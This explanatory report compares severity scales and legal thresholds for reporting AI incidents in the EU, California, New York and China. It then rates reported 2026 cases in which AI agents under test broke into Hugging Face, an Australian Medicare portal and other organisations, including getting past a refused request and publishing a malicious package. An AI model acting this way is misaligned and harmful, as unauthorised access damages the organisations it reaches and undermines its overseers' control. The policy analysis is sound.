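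The legal definition of "catastrophic risk" here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

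California protects model weights much less than the European code does. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, a developer that had signed the code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. In California, the theft would not become a critical safety incident until it led to an injury, which the developer might never learn about.

California is also stricter than the EU about the cause in the categories that require harm. The event must be one that "results in" death or injury, or one "causing" it, and the definition has no equivalent of the EU's reasonable likelihood standard. A developer that thinks its model probably contributed to a death therefore has a reason to keep investigating before it calls the event an incident. California does count one kind of event without harm, whereas the EU generally requires harm.

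Worst-case reasoning affects how soon a developer must report an incident. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours instead of 15 days. An event outside the four categories doesn't become reportable just because it poses such a risk.

Suppose the agent in the water case runs on a frontier model and poisoned customers are in hospital. If the agent changed the chlorine settings against its developer's wishes, this might count under SB 53 as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. If an intruder changed them with a stolen password, nobody accessed the model's weights and the developer never lost control of the model, so the same injuries might not be reportable. Whether the state learns of the event could therefore depend on who made the logins, which is not yet known.

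Whether harm meets a threshold can also depend on how incidents are counted. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether the same failure in many deployments is one event or several. If the agent seriously injured 20 people at each of three utilities, the 60 injuries would exceed California's threshold for a catastrophic risk if counted as one incident, but each of three separate incidents would fall well below it.

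### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a different rule in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version based its definition of a reportable incident on "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. An incident could be reportable before such harm occurred, for example if someone stole a model's weights in circumstances that clearly increased the risk of critical harm.

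The final version of New York's law, amended in 2026, adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. A single injury can now be enough to qualify, whereas the earlier version was concerned with harm to a hundred people. But stolen model weights no longer count until somebody is hurt.

New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. California normally allows 15 days for the same kind of event. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary that Mondaq published in April 2026.

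### China's two reporting duties

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's duty comes from a regulation on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Companies must give users a way to report problems and must report "illegal content" to the government. The duty depends on what the system produced, whether or not anyone read it or was harmed. This makes a reportable incident easy to confirm, but it leaves out an agent that changes a pump setting without producing any content.

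China has a broader reporting duty for cybersecurity incidents, including those that involve AI. Measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, have been in force since November 2025 and require network operators to sort incidents into four levels: general, relatively major, major and especially major. The criteria include how long a system was down, how many people were affected and how much money was lost, but also how serious a threat the incident poses to national security or public order. Operators of critical infrastructure must report incidents at the second level or above within one hour, and most other operators must do so within four.

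Here a severity scale serves as a legal threshold, since an operator has to choose a level before it knows whether it must report. An operator can't establish much in an hour, so if it can't yet determine the cause, it may report the basic facts and add the rest later. The threat criterion also makes Piet's reasoning part of setting the level, which the European and American laws largely avoid.

### Why most of the thresholds wait for harm

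When a rule requires established harm, regulators can check whether a company has complied. A company that fails to report a death has clearly broken the rule, but if possible deaths also counted, it could excuse not reporting one by saying it thought the danger remote. A law that covered near misses would also bring in far more reports.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* distinguishes reporting systems meant for learning from those meant for holding companies accountable. It finds that few systems do both, because people are reluctant to describe their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. In one of its aviation examples, the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, alongside its mandatory rules. This suggests that AI could also have mandatory reports of serious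 harm and voluntary reports of near misses.

Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries treat collecting them as a standard part of detection. A law that calls an incident serious only if it caused harm is easier to defend when another system catches near misses. Without one, the authorities may first hear of a dangerous flaw when it injures someone.

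### How the MIT tracker grades harm

The European and American reporting laws don't assign severity levels. The best-known scale for AI incidents comes from the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which rates the entries in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates 13 kinds of harm separately on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

Ten of these come from earlier work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They cover damage to property, infrastructure, the environment and people's finances, as well as bodily injury, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms and loss of privacy. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker doesn't give an incident a single overall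 level, and its team doesn't claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

A language model does the rating. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool, which sent two separate requests to a Claude model. In the first, the model summarised the reports of an incident and listed the harms. In the second, it rated the severity of those harms from the structured list alone. Mylius, who built the tool, withheld the original reports at that stage because their commentary had contributed to wrong classifications. The tool also recorded the reasons for its ratings and a confidence level, given the information available.

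His spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. On a five-level scale, two points can separate a minor harm from a severe one. Disagreement was more common for qualitative harms, such as those to civil rights, than for harms that can be counted. The tracker's team now reports that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the study behind this. The team still advises treating patterns in the data as indicative.

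The scale is close to Dana's approach, because it rates the reported harm from an incident. But besides ratings for direct and indirect harm, its data include inferred ratings, which could cover a loss that probably occurred although no report mentioned it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, which analyses ten of the harms, doesn't describe any rating for harm that could have occurred but didn't.

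Inferred ratings tend to be higher. The paper gives each set of ratings a score that rises as more incidents receive high levels. Environmental harm, where almost all the ratings are low, scores 0.25.

| Kind of harm | Direct | Indirect | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.297 | 0.358 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.261 | 0.277 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.252 |

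The inferred score was at least as high as the direct one for all ten harms. The gap was widest for financial harm and almost disappeared for physical harm and infrastructure. One likely reason is that news reports usually mention deaths and power cuts but often leave out how much fraud victims lost. Most ratings were low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents received a 1 and only 10 received a 5.

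"Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. If an engineer stopped a lethal chlorine dose a second before its release, the incident would therefore be negligible for physical harm. On the older CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database also hosts, "severe" covers cases in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". The same event could be severe on that scale and negligible on MIT's, even if raters agreed on the facts.

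The names of severity levels are no guide either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* adapted its rubric from CSET's and Mylius's work, and in it "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" extends up to a million deaths. California's law uses "catastrophic" for a risk to more than 50 people, while the survey's experts used it for more than a million deaths.

### The reporting rules side by side

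The OECD's definitions are included for comparison, although they create no legal duty.

| Text | Trigger | Certainty required | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Actual harm for an incident, plausible harm for a hazard | Not specified | None | Not a law |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | No separate test of cause | 2 days | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
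| EU AI Act, death | A person has died | Suspicion that the system caused it | 10 days | Same |
| EU AI Act, other serious incidents | Serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | Reasonable likelihood of a causal link | 15 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Reasonable likelihood that the model was involved in causing it | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | August 2025, for companies that signed |
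| California SB 53, three categories | Death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk | The event must have caused the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | January 2026 |
| California SB 53, deception | A model deceives its developer, with no harm needed | Behaviour must demonstrate materially increased risk | Same | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
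| China, generative AI | Illegal content | The company has found the content | No fixed number of hours | August 2023 |
| China, cybersecurity | An incident at the second of four levels or higher | Cause may still be unknown | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | November 2025 |

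## What level would the AI incidents of 2026 have received, and when?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into computers belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian government and at least three other organisations. Nobody has reported an injury from the break-ins, so California's harm-based categories would not have covered them. The companies and the government published dated accounts of what they learned, so we can work out what Dana and Piet could have said on each day.

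The scale below extends the one from the water case by filling in the gaps and adding stolen data. The levels are illustrative, since officials and companies described the incidents in words and nobody in authority assigned these numbers.

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | No harm, or a trivial one, such as an intruder reading files that are not sensitive |
| 2 | A short local disruption without injuries, or limited harm that a few organisations can repair within weeks |
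| 3 | Lasting damage to an organisation, or exposure of sensitive data about many people |
| 4 | Dozens of people in hospital, or break-ins at hundreds of organisations through one weak point |
| 5 | Many deaths, or the loss of an essential service across much of a country |

No worst case below reaches level 5, because the agents got into computers that held software and data, not ones that ran pumps or power stations.

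### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers use Hugging Face to share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July while looking for answers to the test. By the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

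| Date | What people knew | Confirmed evidence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI was dealing with an outage in an internal service, and some staff had seen agents online without permission in late May | 1 | 4 |
| 11–12 July | Nobody had reported the break-in | None | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reported an unknown intruder | 2 | 4 |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its own models were responsible | 2 | 4 |
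| 28 July to 3 August | The only customer content accessed was five datasets, and OpenAI had found nothing else as severe | 2 | 3 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research groups published their reports | 2 | 3 |

Hugging Face noticed the intruder and went public five days after the break-in began. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. The company had checked its software packages and found them clean, and it had no evidence of tampering with the public models. It was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

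Dana would have rated this 2. Piet would have noticed that Hugging Face was advising its users to replace their access keys as a precaution. If the intruder had copied those keys, it might have used them to enter hundreds of customers' own systems, which would be a 4. It would also have been a 4 if customers had installed software the intruder had altered, but the software packages had already been found clean.

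OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI (2026)). "Unprecedented" describes how new the attack was, and a new kind of attack may do little damage.

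Knowing the cause would have changed Piet's reasons but not his level. Agents looking for test answers were less likely than criminals to sell what they found, but the same models might have broken into other organisations too. The incident was also not over on 16 July, because the models stayed active inside OpenAI's own network until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a related point about motive in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), asking readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, which he said would cause an international crisis. In that case a rater might reasonably have feared much worse.

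Two findings lowered the worst case. On 28 July OpenAI said its review so far had found no other activity of the same severity or scale. It did find that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read. By 3 August Schneier had quoted a statement that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the hacking tests. Hugging Face had by then examined the attack in detail, and one of its staff told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A 3 was still plausible because OpenAI had not finished searching its records.

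The August reports described a larger intrusion than the July statements had. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its messaging platform, and some had copied private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that the agents had reached other outside companies' systems. None of this caused lasting damage or leaked information about many people, so the confirmed level stays at 2.

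Confidence in the upper limit depends on who checked it. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike and asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. But according to Fortune (2026), it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of the weeks before 7 July.

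The best argument for a worst-case rating also comes from those weeks. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity had caused an outage in an internal service. It repaired and later rebuilt the service, and restarted the hacking tests. In late May an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the people handling the outage did not understand what that meant. Dana would have rated the outage 1, which would have been right for the harm so far. If Piet had known about the May sighting, he could have argued that models built to be good at hacking might break into outside organisations, and rated it 4. That would have been two levels above what followed, but the tests might have stayed off until OpenAI had fixed the problem.

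### The Medicare statistics portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine as part of an internal test when a portal that publishes Medicare statistics refused it some information. The agent got in anyway and read files that were not public. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was 18 June in the United States, so news reports give both dates.

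| Date in Australia | What people knew | Confirmed evidence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody had noticed the access | None | None |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of past tests | 1 | 3 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 1 | 3 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed that the weakness was real | 1 | 3 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announced the breach and said the portal was not sensitive | 1 | 2 |

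Emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November make it possible to follow the delay step by step. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. The 97 days between the breach and the announcement divide up as follows:

- 54 days before OpenAI's security team had recorded the access
- 29 days before OpenAI told Services Australia
- 1 day before anyone there read the email
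- 8 days before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it
- 5 days before the public did

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay in notifying the government as 84 days because it counts from the American date to the Australian one. The delay is 83 days when both dates are Australian.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first was sensible, but OpenAI was poorly placed to settle the most important question, whether the portal could lead to patients' records. Piet's 3 depends on the answer. OpenAI could search its logs for signs that the agent had seen such records, and found none. Services Australia knew that the portal held only aggregate statistics, with no individual medical or financial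 data, so a phone call in August might have lowered the worst case to 2 within days. Finding out whether the agent could have moved from the portal to other systems still needed forensic work.

The form of the notice also slowed the response. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". The OECD's definitions would class that as a hazard, although an agent had already used the vulnerability to read internal files and write a small test file. Staff dealt with the email in their daily inbox check and spent the next few days confirming the vulnerability. A level of 1, based on confirmed evidence, would probably not have hurried them. If the email had given a worst-case level of 3 and explained that patients' data might be at risk, staff might have passed it to someone senior on the first day.

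Australian ministers came closest to giving an official rating. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, said the impact was "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). These statements are compatible because Albanese was judging what OpenAI's agent had done, while Marles was judging how much harm it had caused. Marles's description fits a rating of 1, or at most 2.

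Marles may have been too quick to reassure people about other websites. He said that the agents' contacts with three other government bodies, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also broken into a New South Wales government website in June and seen non-public historical data, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. If that was the bureau's site, the finding of normal contact was soon contradicted. Either way, a rater counting all the agents' activity in Australia would have had to add another break-in after the September announcement.

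### Anthropic's three break-ins

Two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking whether its own Claude models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and, within a day, found six in which a model had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the model did in each run. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests.

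The most serious case, in Anthropic's view, involved four runs by Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's working data. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

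| Date | What people knew | Confirmed evidence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it later reached had noticed | None | None |
| 24 July | Anthropic had found all three break-ins in its records but had not told the victims | 2 | 4 |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account, and two victims were repairing their systems | 2 | 3 |

On 24 July Piet could have justified a 4 because the security company's credentials might have given access to its customers. The published details make this less likely. The package registry's own security system removed the package, only 15 systems had run it, and Anthropic reported that each model kept working on its assigned exercise. But this evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's records of what its models did. The victims' logs could contain something Anthropic could not see, and on 30 July it was still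 trying to reach one of the three organisations, so a 3 is still plausible.

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The company has an obvious interest in this milder explanation of the cause. It said it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts. The review's conclusion could change Piet's rating but not Dana's, because a model that attacks only by mistake is less likely to attack again once somebody corrects the mistake.

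### The British test runs

In July, malicious code from test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reportedly reached an open-source project, whose maintainer rejected it. OpenAI later said that incidents involving the institute were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

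Dana would rate this 1. Piet's level would depend on when he rated it and how many people use the software. While the code was waiting for a decision, his worst case might have been a 2 for a program with a few dozen users, or a 4 for one that hundreds of companies install automatically. Once the maintainer refused the code, the worst case would fall to 1, unless the same runs had sent code elsewhere. Working out the lag would also require knowing when the code arrived and when the institute noticed.

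The British case is close to that of Anthropic's software package, except that the maintainer checked the code before publication. The registry accepted Anthropic's package and removed it an hour later, after 15 systems had run it. A confirmed-evidence rating gives the British case a lower level because one person reviewed the code properly. On INES, raters would also ask how many safeguards remained, which here was a single reviewer.

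### How long the incidents went unrated

| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Public learned | Event to discovery by developer | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 16 July | 8 days | 5 days, or 10 for the cause |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 12 August | 24 September | 54 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic, earliest break-in | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days | 91 to 120 days |

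At Fukushima everyone knew there had been an accident, and the argument was about its level. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, most of the delay came before anyone knew there was an incident to rate. Piet would have been no faster than Dana during those weeks, because a worst-case rating also requires a report that something has happened.

Hugging Face shortened the lag by speaking up. It found the intruder itself and published its account before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its records, and in a day it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since the spring. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own review after the same attack. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they might still not know without these searches.

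Once people knew about the incidents, the confirmed-evidence levels hardly moved. Hugging Face stayed at 2, Medicare at 1 and Anthropic's cases at 2, partly because each company had time to investigate before it published anything. Dana's clearest failure was rating OpenAI's outage on 5 July a 1, which was accurate but gave no warning of the break-in six days later. In all three cases, Piet's first level was two steps above the harm known at the time, and the first evidence for lowering it came six days to six weeks later. That is much less inflation than in the scores for software flaws. But three incidents are very few, and a moderate worst case is easier to choose once the outcome is known; in July, a nervous rater might have given Hugging Face a 5.

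Dubach argues that changes to a public account are not a sign of failure as long as each correction is dated, because readers can then see what the organisations knew and when. OpenAI dated its updates of 28 and 29 July and placed them above its original statement. Raters could likewise give the date and reason when they lower a level from 4 to 3, which would make the new rating easier to trust than a 3 with no history.

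### One incident or more than a hundred

These levels treat each break-in as a separate event. If everything OpenAI's agents did during tests were rated as one incident, the confirmed harm would have grown for months. On 21 July there was one known victim. A week later OpenAI added the four accounts on other services, and in August it described a break-in at a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. In September it revealed six other cases of agents misbehaving, and then came the Medicare portal and the New South Wales site. The News International reports that OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations and expects to notify more as it works back through its records month by month. The review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

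OpenAI says it prefers to notify an organisation when its models' activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information they saw may have been meant for the public, so a notification doesn't prove a break-in. If most of the 100 organisations lost nothing, the combined incident stays at 2. If dozens of them lost private data, it would be at least a 3. Piet's worst case of 21 July, that the same models had broken into many other organisations, would then look much closer to what happened.

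## How can one scale use both kinds of evidence?

A rater needed two columns for the 2026 break-ins, one for confirmed evidence and one for the worst case. Nuclear plant operators, network defenders, airline regulators and epidemiologists also need both kinds of evidence, and they combine them in different ways.

### Emergency classes at nuclear plants

When something goes wrong at an American nuclear plant, staff declare an emergency class, which is separate from any INES level. The NRC's *Emergency classifications* page defines the classes as sets of plant conditions that indicate the level of risk to the public, so staff can declare a class before any radioactive material escapes. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* page also lists the actions each class triggers.

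| Class | Condition of the plant | Expected release | What it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety could degrade, or there may be a security threat | None that needs action off site, unless safety systems degrade further | Staff prepare for the next steps |
| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially, or could | Far below the limits for protecting the public | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
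| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have suffered major failures, or probably will | Below the limits beyond the site boundary | Emergency centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
| General Emergency | The core is substantially damaged or soon will be, and an uncontrolled release is possible | May exceed the limits beyond the site | Planned measures to protect the public |

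A reactor that loses its cooling can be rated no higher than a provisional Level 3 on INES while its fuel is intact. Staff using the emergency classes would declare a General Emergency once they judged that serious core damage was imminent and could lead to an uncontrolled release. They would also declare one if attackers took physical control of the plant, although INES doesn't rate malicious acts that expose people to radiation.

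Staff also declare a class much faster than the NRC proposes an INES level. According to the NRC, staff have 15 minutes from the first indications to declare a class and another 15 to notify the state and county. They must tell the NRC within an hour of the declaration. The NRC office that proposes an INES level usually has 48 hours.

In 2013 American nuclear plants declared 29 Unusual Events, three Alerts and nothing more serious, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry. The top classes stayed rare even though the scale counts potential harm, probably because staff apply conditions that engineers wrote down in advance and don't have to imagine a worst case during the event. But one year without a General Emergency can't show how often one would be a false alarm.

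### A cyber scale based on likely effects

The US government rates cyber incidents on a single scale from 0 to 5 that came with a 2016 presidential directive. The level numbers below come from SecurityWeek, and the wording comes from the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) of US-CERT, the government's cyber emergency team.

| Level | Colour | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
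| 1 | Green | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 | Yellow | May affect one of these |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of these |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant effect on one of these, other than public confidence |
| 5 | Black | Poses an imminent threat to infrastructure services on a wide scale, the stability of the national government or American lives |

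According to Cyber Defense Magazine, an incident at Level 3 or above counts as a "significant cyber incident" and calls for a coordinated federal response. The White House announcement, archived by the American Presidency Project, acknowledged that important facts, such as the attacker's identity, may be unknown at first. A rater therefore has to judge what will probably happen, much as the IAEA now advises for INES.

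Levels 1 to 3 differ in how likely the harm is, while Levels 3 and 4 differ in how large it is. Read literally, the scale puts a 5% chance of a mass poisoning at Level 1 because the harm is "unlikely". If "likely" means more than an even chance, then under the quantile rule, waiting until harm is likely is the right policy only when understating severity is no worse than overstating it. The directive also gave officials no standard method for ranking incidents, according to *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

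An agency must report a possible compromise to US-CERT within an hour, and US-CERT sends back a rating within another hour. Its analysts rate the incident by scoring eight attributes. Some describe what has already happened, such as the effect on services, the data lost and the effort needed to recover. Another, "potential impact", is an estimate of what the country would suffer if the affected organisation stopped working entirely. The analysts make this estimate without asking the organisation that reported the incident.

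The National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) combines its attribute scores into a weighted mean from 0 to 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. An average can hide a serious possibility. Suppose an intruder had reached a company vital to the power supply but had not yet done anything. If the eight attributes had equal weights, and potential impact scored 100 while the others scored 0, the total would be 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5, the same as for an incident that scored 12.5 on every attribute. The real weights are different, and outsiders can't check them because US-CERT's public *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* uses made-up values.

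The UK has six categories of cyber incident, with Category 1 the most serious. Category 5 includes both an attack on a small organisation and "preliminary indications of cyber activity" against a large one or the government, according to the Scottish technology site DIGIT. Like INES, the British scale ranks potential harm lower than the same harm when it occurs.

### Near misses in aviation and single cases of disease

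The EU's common risk classification scheme for aviation, which the European Commission adopted in 2020, gives each occurrence a letter and a number, regardless of how it ended. The letter represents the worst accident that the occurrence could plausibly have become, based mainly on how many people might have died. The number shows how close it came to that accident, based on which safety barriers failed and which held. If two full airliners nearly collide on a runway, they get a very severe letter even if nobody is hurt. The number is worse if they missed each other by luck than if an alarm in the control tower stopped one of them in good time.

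Assessors keep the letter and the number in the aviation score separate, so a reader can tell a narrow escape from a remote possibility. INES and the American cyber score lose that information. However, the aviation score leaves out the harm that occurred, so it can't replace a record of casualties.

The WHO's International Health Regulations require countries to notify the WHO of any case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, without first rating its severity. For other events, officials consider whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify the WHO if at least two of these are true.

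A case of smallpox is confirmed evidence that one person is ill. The requirement to report it also reflects a judgement about how bad an outbreak could become. Experts made that judgement when they wrote the list, so nobody has to argue about it when a case appears. The list covers only dangers the experts had already thought of, so the regulations also need the general questions.

### Eight criteria for AI incidents

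These schemes influenced the test that Gomez's team designed for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) set out the full framework in April, and the *Stress-testing* paper is a shorter workshop version. The team reduced 27 factors to eight criteria, which a rater works through in order. They left out intent, partly because a rater can rarely establish it early on.

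| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Discard if it wasn't, but keep doubtful cases for now |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue, since no field is excluded |
| 3 | Has one of three listed triggers occurred? | Escalate |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | Rate the related incidents together |
| 5 | Has any recognised kind of harm reached Level 4 or 5 on MIT's scale? | Escalate |
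| 6 | Has harm crossed borders, or is it spreading across them? | Escalate or alert, depending on what is needed to stop it |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Has a near miss exposed a weakness that other developers or countries may share? | Alert |

Escalation means asking other countries to act together, while an alert offers them information or support. Under criterion 4, incidents count as related if they share a cause and occur close together in time. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar way of using AI, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.

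Criterion 3 needs no confirmed harm. Its triggers are:

- an AI system has given someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has taken the weights of a model that would make misuse significantly easier, and nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained
- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents

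The team considers escalating without confirmed harm justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is probable if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger developing and the harm it causes.

The probability condition is the hardest to establish, because there have been too few thefts of powerful models to show how often they end in disaster. A summary in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) lists only the short time and the limited view. The triggers may not need a high probability. The burden of warning other governments is small compared with the harm of a biological attack, so under the cost-loss rule even a 1% chance of an attack could justify a warning.

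The team also uses a worst case to judge how much of the harm is permanent. It calls this D, a number from 0 if people can restore everything to 1 if they can restore nothing. The rater asks whether someone can stop the process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. It may take hours to establish whether the process can be stopped, but years to judge the effects on society. Early on, the rater therefore uses the highest value of D consistent with the first report and revises it later. The paper relates D to the total damage as follows:

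damage = (cost per victim × number of victims × D) + cost of adjusting to the permanent change

With 10,000 victims losing $1,000 each and an adjustment cost of $2 million, the damage is $7 million if D is 0.5 and $12 million if D is 1. The team presents the formula as background, and only the worst-case D affects the decision. The team argues that lowering a rating too soon can mean passing up responses that will not be available later. The same argument counts against some precautions, since a utility can't undo draining its reservoir.

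### What ten incidents showed

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and to variants in which they changed details such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents escalated, two led to an alert and three were discards:

- Escalated: a spying campaign in which hackers backed by a state used Anthropic's Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, and a network of websites that planted Russian propaganda in AI training data.
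- Alert: the exposed database of the agent platform Moltbook, and an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
- Discarded: the alleged ricin plot, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

The Moltbook case is the most direct test of how the framework handles both kinds of evidence. Its realised severity was 2–3, partly because the researchers who found the security hole reported it and the exposure ended within hours. Its potential severity was 4–5, because the stolen tokens could have let criminals control agents with permission to handle money. Criterion 5 did not escalate the case, since MIT's scale measures only harm that has occurred. The case met Criterion 8 as a near miss, but that could lead only to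 an alert. So unless one of the three triggers applies or harm is already spreading, potential harm has a limited effect, similar to the Level 3 cap on INES.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret. The team discarded the targeting case as military, although the published criteria exclude no field and the team estimated the severity at 5. According to one passage of the preprint, the deepfakes escalated because of their combined severity, but according to another, they did not reach Level 4 for any kind of harm and escalated because they crossed borders. The team uses the school shooting to illustrate the danger of waiting for confirmation, yet the case fails criterion 1 because AI did not cause the attack.

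The team acknowledges that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. It chose the incidents to cover many types and test difficult boundaries, so the five escalations don't show how many real incidents would qualify. No independent panel had decided in advance which incidents deserved a response, so the test could show which criteria are hard to apply but not how often they lead to the right decision. The sample also lacks the large set of harmless events needed to measure how often the triggers cause false alarms. The team recommends exercises in which people from different organisations rate the same incidents.

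### Two levels with a confidence mark

An AI scale could have a confirmed level and a worst-case level side by side, as the Moltbook assessment did. Dana and Piet would no longer have to argue over one number, and readers could see how much was still uncertain.

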